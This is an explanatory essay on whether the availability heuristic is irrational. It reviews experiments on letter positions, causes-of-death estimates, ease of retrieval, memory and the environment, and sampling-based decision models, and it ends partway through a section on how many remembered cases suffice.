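# Is the Availability Heuristic Irrational? Sampling from Memory and the Overweighting of Extreme Events

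## What is the availability heuristic, and why was it read as a sign of irrationality?

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut for judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone who wonders whether divorce is common in her town thinks of the divorced couples she knows, and if several names come to mind at once, she concludes that it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described and named the shortcut in 1973, and textbooks on human judgment have regularly covered it ever since.

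The heuristic mostly works, because common things are mostly easy to recall. When something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall, the heuristic produces errors in a predictable direction, which psychologists call availability bias. The heuristic is a procedure that gives right answers as well as wrong ones, and the bias is only the systematic error, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Since the 1970s many writers have cited the bias as evidence that people reason irrationally. A newer argument holds that people who have time for only a few thoughts before deciding should think of extreme possibilities more often than those possibilities occur.

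### The experiments of 1973

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) started from perhaps the oldest law of memory, that repetition strengthens associations. People using the availability heuristic apply this law in reverse, inferring that something happens often because the association feels strong. They may recall instances, such as divorces among their acquaintances, or construct them, such as ways a politician might lose an election. They only need to sense how hard the recall or construction would be, much as one can see that a puzzle is difficult without solving it.

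Their first two studies tested whether people can sense this. In Study 1, 42 students looked at grids of nine letters. For some grids they had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from the letters in two minutes, and for others they spent the two minutes making words. The grid XUZONLCJM yielded 1.3 words on average and TAPCERHOB yielded 22.4. Across sixteen grids, average estimates and average output correlated at 0.96. In Study 2, 28 people followed the same procedure but recalled members of categories such as Russian novelists, flowers and four-legged animals, and the correlation was 0.93.

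Those figures are very high, but they describe groups. Different people made the estimates and produced the words for any given grid, so the correlation shows that students as a group can tell rich grids from poor ones, and it is weaker evidence about any single student. The estimates also varied less than the real output, ranging from 4.9 to 16.0 words where the output ranged from 1.3 to 22.4, so the students overestimated the worst grid and underestimated the best.

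In these studies, "ease" meant the number of items people could produce. Social psychologists later ran many experiments on the feeling of ease itself, but the evidence from those is weaker. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can account for all of some 200 significant results. This criticism does not apply to the earlier studies with the grids and the novelists.

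In Study 3, the most famous of the 1973 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) was more likely to be the first or the third letter of a word in an English text, leaving out words of one or two letters. All five are more common in third place. In a typical text, words with K as the third letter outnumber words that begin with K by two to one. But words that begin with K are easier to recall than words such as *ask* and *like*, because people search their memory far more easily by first letter than by third. Of the participants, 105 judged the first position more likely for most of the letters, and 47 judged the third more likely for most. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared in first place twice as often as in third.

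The error appeared both when each person judged a single letter and when separate groups judged the two positions, and paying people for accuracy made no difference. *Many Labs 3*, a large replication project of 2016, put the question to about 2,900 participants. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as a successful replication, with answers leaning toward the first position by about half a standard deviation. How much five chosen letters can show about judgment in general is still disputed.

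Study 8 tested how fame affects judgments of frequency. People listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists mixed 19 very famous women with 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes, so the more famous group was always smaller. One set of listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another set, 99 people, said whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them picked the sex with the famous names. Those 80 were wrong, but the groups differed by only one name, which no listener could have noticed without keeping a tally. The study is good evidence that fame biases judgments toward the more famous group, but it doesn't show that the bias is large.

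The shortcut also misleads people when they have to imagine cases. Ten people can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, since every choice of two members leaves eight behind. But committees of two are much easier to picture, and the median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

Tversky and Kahneman drew a mild conclusion. They called availability "an ecologically valid clue", meaning that in everyday life frequent events are easier to recall or imagine than infrequent ones. In a tenth study, on pairs of personality traits, they described the frequency judgments as generally accurate, with a slight but highly systematic bias toward pairs that go naturally together. Their technical report from August of the same year, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), calls heuristics of this kind economical and usually effective. It compares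 them to the way people see distance, where a sharply outlined hill looks near and a blurred one looks far. This rule is reasonable because distant things in any given scene do look less sharp. It leads to errors on very clear or hazy days, but nobody treats those errors as a sign that human eyesight is defective.

### From shortcut to verdict

Other people, with some help from the two researchers who introduced it, presented the availability heuristic as alarming evidence of human irrationality. Lopes (1991), in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, traced how this happened. In passages that Collins (2018) reprints in a blog post of the same title, Lopes recalls that before about 1970 most researchers thought people were rather good at making decisions; the most cited review of the period was titled "Man as an intuitive statistician". That view changed because researchers began to emphasise some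 results over others, not because participants performed worse or were held to a higher standard.

Lopes attributes much of this reading to one article, the summary that Tversky and Kahneman published in *Science* in 1974. They begin by promising to show that people rely on a few principles to simplify hard judgments, but in the closing discussion they describe the article as being about cognitive biases. About a fifth of the citations to it came from outside psychology, and by Lopes's count, all of those used it to support the unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers, leaving out the details of the experiments.

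One of those details is the choice of letters. By Lopes's count, twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common at the start of a word and eight are more common in third position. All five letters in the study came from the eight. Lopes does not call this a trick, and it was not one. People who say that B is more common at the start of words may be going by ease of recall, or they may simply know it, since it is true. To find out which method people use, a study needs letters for which ease of recall gives the wrong answer. But items chosen for that purpose cannot also measure how often people go wrong in ordinary life. Somebody who answered "first position" every time would be right for twelve of the twenty consonants, which is better than chance but far from perfect. The 1973 data are compatible with a fairly wide range of views of how competent people are.

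The opinions that spread were pessimistic. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, collects a number of them. Nisbett and Borgida wrote in 1975 of "bleak implications" for the rationality of ordinary people. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded in 1976 that people lack the right mental programs for many important judgments, and that the species had never had the chance to evolve an intellect that could handle uncertainty. In 1994 Piattelli-Palmarini described human beings as "uniformly probability-blind". These opinions were about the whole family of heuristics, including availability.

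Samuels and colleagues sort the claims by how much evidence supports them. They think it is a core claim of the research that people's probability judgments regularly depart from the proper norms on a large number of problems, and another that heuristics cause many of these departures. No experiment supports the further claim that people have only faulty heuristics to think with. Kahneman and Tversky rejected that claim in their more careful writing, although some of their looser sentences suggest it.

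Popular writing seldom kept that distinction. A piece in Times Higher Education listed the tendency to choose whatever first comes to mind among the reasons for irrational thinking, and gave the example that most people believe murders are more common than suicides, when the reverse is true. The Skeptic's Dictionary entry *availability error* calls such rules of thumb "often instinctive and irrational". Research instruments also still link availability to irrationality. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a catalogue of tests of individual differences in rationality, includes availability tasks.

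Stuart Sutherland's book *Irrationality* is a more interesting case. According to Bobulous' *Irrationality by Stuart Sutherland*, a review on a personal website, the book treats the availability error as all-pervasive, yet it defines an irrational thought process as one whose conclusion falls short of the best that the person could have reached from the evidence in the time available. That last condition does a lot of work. By Sutherland's own definition, a mistake that comes from the best possible use of too little time is not irrational, and to convict the availability heuristic one would have to show that a person in the same hurry could have done better. The letter study, with its unhurried questionnaire, comes closer to showing this than one might expect, since people who had a reason to try harder did no better. For quick decisions about danger the question is much more open. (Philosophers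 also disagree about whether breaking the rules of probability is enough to make anybody irrational in the first place.)

### Two errors under one name

By the time psychologists came to defend the availability bias, the phrase covered two different things. The first is the effect in the experiments above, where people misjudge a frequency because something other than frequency makes the instances easy or hard to bring to mind. With the letters the cause was the way people search for words, and with the names it was fame. Nothing was at stake in either case, since it doesn't matter to anyone's life where R falls in a word or how many actresses were on the tape.

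The second is the overweighting of extreme events. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated it near the end of their 1973 paper, where they remark that people are preoccupied with very desirable outcomes, such as winning a sweepstake, and very undesirable ones, such as a plane crash. This preoccupation makes the outcomes more available, so they may seem more likely than they are. This was a conjecture, and none of the paper's ten studies tested it.

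The heuristic's defenders focus mainly on extreme events. In *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) begin by observing that extreme events come to mind very easily, and that people both overestimate their probability and give them too much weight in decisions. They write that this bias "appears irrational" but may reflect a sensible use of limited time. The longer version, *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, names availability bias as one of the first biases that people took as evidence against human rationality. It cites the 1973 paper for the bias and then, within a few sentences, moves to terrorism, car accidents and casino jackpots, so a reader could easily come away thinking that the theory also explains the letter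 K result.

Lieder and colleagues call an event extreme when it makes a large difference, good or bad, between one choice and another, as a jackpot does between playing the slot machine and leaving the casino. An extreme event need not be rare, and rarity and extremity can have opposite effects on choice. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people who learned about gambles by experience chose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they actually did, and that this tendency was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme.

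Overweighting an event also differs from misjudging its probability. A traveller may know how rarely planes crash and still be unable to choose a holiday without thinking of a crash. Slides from a 2016 talk by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, illustrate the bias by citing the 38 percent of Americans who said they were less likely to travel overseas because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That figure is consistent with overweighting, but it does not by itself show that those people misjudged the odds, or even that they gave the danger too much weight.

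The rational defence applies mainly to this second error. On this defence, some possibilities should come to mind early because so much depends on them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to two sets of words when neither matters more than the other. If the letter error can be excused, it must be for the reason Tversky and Kahneman gave, that the shortcut works well enough elsewhere.

### Expected utility, samples, bias and variance

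The defence uses terms from decision theory and statistics, which a parking example can introduce. Suppose a driver who skips the meter saves £1 nine times out of ten. The tenth time, a warden comes by and the driver ends up £20 worse off than if he had paid. Suppose also that utility, the value an outcome has for him, is proportional to money, so that we can measure it in pounds.

The *expected utility* of skipping the meter is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In this case it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −£1.10. Paying the meter is the baseline, at zero. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, he should choose the option with the higher expected utility, which is to pay.

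Real drivers are not given the probabilities. Lieder and colleagues point out that most decisions outside the laboratory have infinitely many possible outcomes, so nobody could carry out the full sum. A person can instead remember or imagine a few outcomes, called *samples*, and judge from those. Suppose the driver has time for two samples, that outcomes come to mind in proportion to how often they really happen, and that he averages the two.

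| What comes to mind | How often | His estimate | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, twice | 81% | +£1.00 | Skips the meter |
| One fine, one escape | 18% | −£9.50 | Pays |
| Two fines | 1% | −£20.00 | Pays |

Averaged over many such occasions, his estimates come to −£1.10, which is the true value. His *statistical bias*, the gap between the average of an estimate and the true value, is therefore zero. He still makes the wrong choice 81 percent of the time because of *variance*, the scatter of an estimate from one set of samples to the next. Each pair of memories gives him an estimate of either a small gain or a heavy loss, never a figure near the true value. More samples would reduce the scatter, but they take time.

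Statistical bias is a narrower idea than a cognitive bias such as the one Tversky and Kahneman found. It describes a method of estimation and implies no criticism. Suppose a second driver always recalls one escape and one fine, whatever their true frequencies, and averages the two. She gets −£9.50 every time, so her estimate has no variance but a large statistical bias, because it is £8.40 too low. If asked how often wardens come by, she would say half the time, which is badly wrong. She still makes the right choice, which is to pay the meter on every visit.

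Her method doesn't work well in every car park. In a town where the warden catches one driver in a hundred, she still pays the meter, even though skipping it would leave her 79p better off on average, if we ignore honesty.

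## Do people overestimate vivid and dramatic events?

The second driver's memory brings up fines too often. Whether such a memory could be sensible matters only if real people have one, and the usual evidence that they do concerns causes of death. Newspapers do report dramatic deaths and leave out dull ones. It is much less certain that, as many textbooks say, people therefore overestimate how often tornadoes, murders and fires kill and underestimate how often diabetes and strokes do.

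### Judging 41 causes of death

The claim goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. The causes ranged from very rare ones such as botulism, which killed about two people a year in the United States, to heart disease, which killed 738,000.

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was. The students chose correctly 71 percent of the time and the league members 77 percent. Most people could pick the bigger killer when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of the students'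 estimates were far off. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents, yet only a fifth of the students picked strokes, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people. They also thought car crashes killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4.

In a later experiment, 74 other students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. To give one group a sense of scale, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. Here are some of that group's average estimates, calculated on a logarithmic scale to limit the effect of a few very large answers.

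| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |

The students' estimates rose far too slowly as the actual number of deaths increased, so they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. For these students, the switch came at about 800 deaths a year. But frequency doesn't fully explain their errors, because they thought fire killed almost twice as many people as drowning when the two killed the same number.

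To separate the two effects, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve through all the estimates and looked at which causes lay above or below it. The causes furthest above it included botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, car accidents and cancer, all of which they described as sensational. Most of those furthest below it, such as asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, were what they called "quiet killers".

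"Overestimated" therefore means overestimated relative to other causes that killed about as many people, a distinction that popular retellings tend to lose. Homicide is on the overestimated list, although the students' figure was less than half the real one. The absolute figures also depended heavily on the hint. A second group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, put homicide at 3,691. The pattern of errors around the curve stayed the same from group to group, and this is what needs explaining.

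Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. In 184 days of the local paper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, they found no reported deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths as suicide deaths and gave them 15 times the space. The number of deaths reported in the paper also correlated with the errors in the direct estimates better than any other measure they tried. They considered other explanations too. For instance, their participants were mostly young, and young people know more victims of car crashes than of strokes.

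They then warned some students about the effects of publicity and vividness, and asked them to allow for these when comparing causes. The warning didn't help. An earlier group had estimated that strokes killed 106 times as many people as botulism, and the warned students estimated 135 times as many, when the true ratio was about 100,000. This could mean that the bias is too deep for people to correct, or that publicity never caused the errors.

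### Why rare things look commoner than they are

People overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. The same pattern, known as the regression effect, appears when they judge how often words or letters occur, so drama isn't needed to explain it.

Suppose that people's estimates move halfway toward 500 on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point between two numbers is the square root of their product. A cause that kills 50 people a year then gets an estimate of √(50 × 500), or about 158, and a cause that kills 5,000 gets √(5,000 × 500), or about 1,581. People overestimate the rare cause and underestimate the common one by a factor of about three, and the hundredfold difference between them shrinks to a tenfold one. Vividness plays no part in this, so the estimate would be the same for shark attacks as for an obscure liver disease that killed as many people.

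Several of the vivid causes of death on the 1978 list are rare, and several of the dull ones are very common. The regression effect alone would therefore make people seem to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues guarded against this by measuring errors from the fitted curve, but comparing people's estimates directly with the mortality tables doesn't correct for it.

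Estimates could drift toward the middle for several reasons, and the simplest is noise. An appendix to *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) gives the argument. If the true and estimated numbers of deaths have the same spread on a logarithmic scale and a correlation of ρ, then for causes whose true value lies a distance x from the average, the average estimate lies only ρx from it. With a correlation of 0.5 and an average of 500, this gives exactly the figures above.

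The formula also works in the other direction. Among the causes that people believe kill 5,000, the true number will average 1,581. So people seem to underestimate common causes when we sort the causes by true frequency, but seem to overestimate the causes they think are common when we sort by their estimates. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in estimates from German students. A consistent habit of squeezing all numbers toward the middle would look the same whichever way we sorted the causes, so the reversal suggests that much of the effect is noise.

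It was not a perfect mirror image, however. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may avoid writing very large numbers, or may lean toward a typical value when unsure, which is a sound way to reduce their average error.

The regression effect doesn't explain why fire seemed deadlier than drowning, since it depends only on the true frequency and produces the same estimate for any two causes that kill equally often. Such differences must come from what people know or remember about particular causes, or from chance.

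### Counting the deaths one knows about

In their 2005 paper, Hertwig and colleagues mainly examined how people compare two risks. Lichtenstein and colleagues had offered the availability heuristic as an explanation after seeing their results. Hertwig and colleagues wrote that nobody had since tested specific predictions from it, so they specified four possible mechanisms precisely enough to predict what share of people would choose each cause.

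Under *availability by recall*, people count the cases they remember among family, friends and acquaintances. If a group remembers thirty deaths from one cause and ten from another, 75 percent of people should choose the first. Under *fluency*, people go by how readily the name of the cause comes to mind, which the researchers estimated from the number of mentions in German newspapers. Under *regressed frequency*, people know roughly how often each event happens, but their estimates are all pulled 10 percent of the way toward the average. Under the *risk category* mechanism, people know only that diseases kill more people than accidents, and accidents more than natural hazards.

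Students in Berlin compared the 106 pairs from 1978, along with pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases. Another 80 students then worked through much larger sets of cancers or infections. Over all 736 comparisons, the predicted share of people choosing a cause typically differed from the actual share by 19.8 percentage points for availability by recall, 20.5 for regressed frequency, 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for risk categories. Paying people for accuracy changed neither their answers nor this ranking.

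The two best accounts performed almost equally well, although one assumes that people consult a few personal memories and the other that they have imprecise knowledge of the national statistics. This is because personal memories reflect actual mortality fairly well. When 40 people listed the deaths they knew of in their own circles, the ranking of causes by number of cases correlated at 0.77 with the ranking by actual mortality. This evidence contradicts the assumption by Lichtenstein and colleagues that the number of cases people can recall hardly depends on the true frequency.

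The two accounts make different predictions for some pairs. In 199 of the comparisons, most people chose the wrong cause. Regressed frequency cannot explain any of these errors, because pulling all the numbers toward the average never changes their order. Availability by recall correctly predicted 162 of them, but it also predicted that most people would be wrong in 74 comparisons where most were right.

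Hertwig and colleagues also tried to predict each student's choices from that student's own memories. For cancers, recall matched 78 percent of choices, compared with 63 percent for regressed frequency. For infections, both matched about 62 percent. But recall could be used to predict only about a quarter of the comparisons, because most students knew nobody with either disease. People must be choosing some other way the rest of the time, and Hertwig and colleagues think they switch between strategies depending on what they remember.

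The version of availability that did well here differs from the textbook version, in which people draw on everything they have read and watched. Fluency, the mechanism closest to the textbook version, came third and did well only for cancers.

### Biased media, unbiased minds?

Lichtenstein and colleagues saw by eye that the causes above their curve were the sensational ones, but they did not test the difference statistically. Pachur (2024) did so in *The perception of dramatic risks*. The test mattered because the 1978 finding had by then become a stock example of the availability heuristic. Pachur quotes Kahneman's 2011 claim that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage".

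Pachur searched 816 articles that cited the 1978 paper, looking for studies that had collected both frequency estimates and some measure of media coverage for the same causes of death. There were only two besides the original, the German study from 2005 and a Swiss study from 2012, and Pachur had worked on both. The three datasets covered 74 Americans, 45 Germans and 85 Swiss.

Pachur used remarks in the 1978 paper and a companion article to classify 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, leaving out two that the remarks did not cover. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each cause seemed on a scale from 1 to 9. Pachur then ranked the causes in each country by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. If drama inflates estimates, dramatic causes should rank higher by estimates than by deaths. The analysis also controlled for each cause's actual rank, so that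 the regression effect would not be mistaken for an effect of drama.

Media coverage showed a large bias in all three countries. It moved dramatic causes up about ten places in a list of 41, relative to undramatic ones. Pachur's Bayes factor for this bias was over 2,000, meaning that the data fit a model with the bias over 2,000 times better than a model without it.

People's estimates looked quite different. The 1978 data favoured an effect of drama by about eight to one, which supports the original observation. The German and Swiss data each favoured no effect by between four and five to one. Combined, the three datasets favoured no effect by about seven to one, and the estimated difference was roughly one place in the list of 41.

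Pachur also found that, after accounting for actual frequency, media coverage predicted people's estimates only in the 1978 data. The number of cases people knew of in their own circles predicted them in all three countries, with a combined Bayes factor of about 120. In each country, deaths among acquaintances also matched the national statistics more closely than media coverage did, so people were relying on the better source. Pachur concludes that people do not simply judge from whatever comes to mind. They may remember a televised murder and still disregard it because they know that television is a poor guide to how often murders happen.

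The paper's subtitle is "Biased media, but unbiased minds", and the second half goes a little beyond the evidence. An appendix adds eight more datasets, mostly American, in which people estimated the same causes of death but nobody had measured media coverage. Across all eleven datasets, the Bayes factors slightly favor no effect of drama, but Pachur calls them inconclusive. Dramatic causes came out about two places too high in a list of 41, and when Pachur used the 250 people's ratings of drama instead of the two categories, the range of plausible effects lay just above zero. Overall, the evidence is compatible with a small bias or none, but hard to reconcile with the large bias that textbooks describe.

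Rankings can also miss some kinds of exaggeration. If everyone's estimates of the death toll from dramatic causes were three times too high but the order of causes stayed the same, Pachur's method would not detect the error. Pachur acknowledges this, but points out that the same method did detect the bias in newspapers and in the 1978 estimates.

The labels also raise a worry about the 1978 result. Lichtenstein and colleagues called certain causes sensational while looking at a list of the ones people had overestimated, and Pachur's two categories rest partly on those remarks. This is why stomach cancer was classed as undramatic, but lung and breast cancer as dramatic. The link between drama and overestimation in the 1978 data is therefore partly true by definition. Definition can't explain all of it, because scores from 250 independent raters gave nearly as strong a result for those data,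 about six to one.

Much of the 1978 paper has held up, but not the general rule that drama inflates people's estimates and that the media are the reason. Newspapers exaggerate dramatic deaths, and people underestimate the differences in frequency between rare and common causes. People also make errors that the regression effect cannot explain and that recur from group to group. The students and the league members, for instance, went wrong on the same pairs in the same directions.

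Pachur's result is about frequency estimates, so it doesn't show whether news coverage affects how worried people are or how risky an activity feels to them. It also has limited bearing on the argument that minds should favour extreme events, because that argument concerns outcomes that are much better or worse than the alternative, and every item on the 1978 list is a cause of death. Dying in a tornado is more dramatic than dying of a stroke, but it isn't obviously much worse. Someone could rank all 41 causes correctly by frequency and still think far too much about a plane crash when choosing between flying and staying at home.

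### The letters again

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) similarly reassessed the 1973 letter study in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, using a wider selection of letters. They asked German speakers whether each of thirteen letters, vowels as well as consonants, was more common as the first or second letter of a word.

They first tested earlier researchers' assumption that words are easier to find by their first letter. One group of students had ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given place, and another group had to say one such word as fast as they could. By either measure, no letter was easier to find in second place than in first. So people who judge by ease of recall should lean toward the first position for all thirteen letters.

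They did not. In three studies with 581 students in all, judgments rose and fell with the true frequencies, though much less steeply. Sedlmeier and colleagues described this with a regression formula, taking the amount of regression, 70 percent, from a study of letter frequencies that Attneave had published in 1953:

estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50%)

For example, the letter G comes first in 98.9 percent of the German words that have it in one of the first two places, and the formula gives an estimate of about 65 percent. R comes first in about 20 percent, and the formula gives 41 percent. The formula fitted the answers better than either version of availability in every study, even the third, where the students had just spent 90 seconds at a time producing words with some of the letters, which should have encouraged them to judge by recall.

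This is good evidence that people learn letter frequencies from reading and do not rely on ease of recall for every letter, but it does not explain away the 1973 result. Regression can pull an estimate toward an even split but not past it, and the 1973 participants' estimates were well past it. The *Many Labs 3* replication found an error in the same direction.

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the original participants may have failed to leave out one- and two-letter words, as instructed, or may have been misled by the choice of five untypical consonants. Either is possible, but the German studies test neither. The one earlier English study with a broader selection, a short paper by White, covered ten consonants and found that most people placed all but K and L correctly. Ease of recall remains a reasonable explanation of a real error for some English letters, but it did badly as a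 general account of how people judge letters.

### Does the feeling of ease matter, or the number of examples?

Both Sedlmeier and Hertwig had to define "ease" before testing it, because Tversky and Kahneman had left two readings open. People might judge by how many examples they recall or by how easy the recall feels. The two normally go together. Someone who knows many divorced couples will think of more of them, and with less effort.

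In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Recalling twelve occasions gives people more evidence of their assertiveness, but it is harder to do. The people who listed twelve should therefore rate themselves as more assertive than those who listed six if the number of examples drives the judgment, and as less assertive if the feeling of ease drives it. They rated themselves as less assertive. Dozens of researchers later used the same design with other topics.

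Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, gathered 142 papers of this kind and found that an effect remained after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish only positive results. Replication Index argues that the correction was too weak. Such statistical arguments rarely settle anything, because each side has to guess at unpublished studies.

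Large new studies are more informative, and their results count against the feeling-of-ease explanation. According to Replication Index, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described in a 2012 conference talk repeating eleven well-known experiments with a nationally representative sample. Only the ease-of-retrieval experiment failed to replicate. Follow-up studies with large samples also failed to find the effect.

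Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, described the effect as robust and tested whether it also shapes how confident eyewitnesses feel. One of their four studies repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people. In three of the studies, the people who were supposed to find the task harder did find it harder, but this had no effect on their ratings of confidence or assertiveness. The lack of an effect in those studies therefore can't be blamed on the task failing to change how difficult recall felt.

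This weakens the case for the availability heuristic less than it might seem to. The grid and category studies of 1973 did not depend on the feeling of ease, and in Hertwig's comparisons a count of remembered cases predicted people's judgments better than either measure of fluency. The evidence better supports the simpler idea that people think of a few cases and judge from those.

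## Why would a mind judge from a few remembered cases?

Judging from a few cases makes sense only if useful cases tend to come to mind and if stopping after a few does little harm to the judgment. Psychologists have mostly studied these two conditions separately, the first through research on forgetting and the second through mathematical models of quick choices.

### Forgetting and the news

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) point out that any system that stores a huge number of items has to make some of them hard to reach, and that it does best when the easiest to reach are those its user will probably need next. They call the chance that a person needs a particular memory at a particular moment its *need probability*, p. In their model, the mind considers memories in order from highest p to lowest and stops when C > pG, where C is the cost of considering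 one more memory and G is the gain from finding the right one.

Testing this requires a record of what people need to remember. Researchers can't record every demand on people's memories, so Anderson and Schooler used three substitutes: two years of *New York Times* headlines, things parents said to small children, and the emails Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. Reading a name in a headline, for instance, requires remembering who that person is. They checked which words or senders had appeared in a stretch of 100 days (or 100 utterances, for the parents) and which ones appeared next.

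A word's past frequency predicted its chance of appearing next almost perfectly. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20 percent chance of being there the next day. Words that had appeared more recently were also more likely to appear again. On the curve that Anderson and Schooler fitted to the headlines, the chance was about 12 percent for a word last seen one day ago, 2.6 percent after ten days and 0.8 percent after fifty. The odds followed a power function, so they shrank by the same proportion each time the delay doubled. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for parents' speech and 0.83 for email, which means each doubling cut the odds by roughly 40 percent.

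Human forgetting has the same shape. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The share of effort he saved when relearning fits the formula 47.56 × T^−0.126, with T in hours, which gives about 32 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. His data do not fit well with a constant fraction of memory being lost each day, as many psychologists had expected.

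The rates are very different, however. Doubling the delay reduced Ebbinghaus's savings by only about 8 percent. Anderson and Schooler's model allows for this because it treats performance as a power function of the odds, so the exponents need not agree. That makes the match in shape less impressive than it first looks, since the theory could have fit almost any rate of forgetting.

The spacing effect is a harder test. People remember more on an immediate test if their two study sessions were close together, and more on a late test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same crossover in the chance that a word would reappear, among words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days. Their explanation is that a name that made the headlines twice in one week, three months ago, probably belonged to a story that is now over, while a name that appeared twice, a month apart,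 is more likely to return.

*The environmental basis of memory* (2023) extended the work to tweets and Reddit comments, and its much larger datasets agree with the earlier ones. But none of the existing mathematical models of memory it tested predicted the detailed patterns well. A new model did better, partly because it accounted for how long an item had kept appearing.

These results help to explain why the availability heuristic mostly works. People will probably need to remember frequent things again, so these come to mind easily. The results also leave room for availability bias. When a woman wonders how common burglaries are, one on her street last week will come to mind quickly. A memory designed to retrieve what she will probably need today would bring it to mind, even if that burglary is a poor guide to the rate over ten years.

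### How many cases are enough?

Even if the right sort of cases come to mind, statisticians would want a lot of them. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, estimated that it would take more than 25,000 observations to be "morally certain" of the probability of an event with two possible outcomes. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how many cases a person needs to make a choice, which is a much easier problem than estimating the probability.

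Take a driver who can reach the airport by the bridge or the tunnel, one of which will be quicker today. Everything she knows about the traffic implies some probability p that it is the bridge, but she can't simply read p off. What she can do is imagine one possible state of the roads and take whichever route is quicker in it. Vul and colleagues assume representative sampling, so the bridge wins in her imagination with probability p. She is then right if she imagines the bridge winning and it does, or imagines the tunnel winning and it does, which has a probability of

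p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, she is right 82 percent of the time, against 90 percent for someone who knows p and always takes the bridge. If p is 0.5, both are right half the time. The gap between them is largest when p is 0.75, where she is right 62.5 percent of the time instead of 75.

She doesn't know in advance which kind of problem she faces, so Vul and colleagues treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Over that range, p² and (1 − p)² each average one third, so one sample gives the right answer 66.7 percent of the time. Someone who knew p would always pick the likelier route and be right 75 percent of the time, because the larger of p and 1 − p averages three quarters.

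With three samples, she goes with the majority. The probability that at least two of the three favour the bridge is q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and she is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which averages 70 percent. Five samples give 71.4 percent. For any odd number of samples k, the shortfall from 75 percent is 1/(4(k + 2)), which is already small at k = 1 and shrinks slowly after that. The first sample adds 16.7 percentage points over a blind guess, and the next two together add 3.3. So few samples are enough because she only needs to know whether p is above or below a half.

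Drawing samples also takes time that she could spend on other choices. Suppose imagining one case takes 0.3 seconds, acting on a choice takes 3 seconds, and she makes such choices for an hour.

| Samples per choice | Right | Choices in an hour | Right answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 1,091 | 727 | 364 |
| 3 | 70% | 923 | 646 | 369 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 800 | 571 | 343 |

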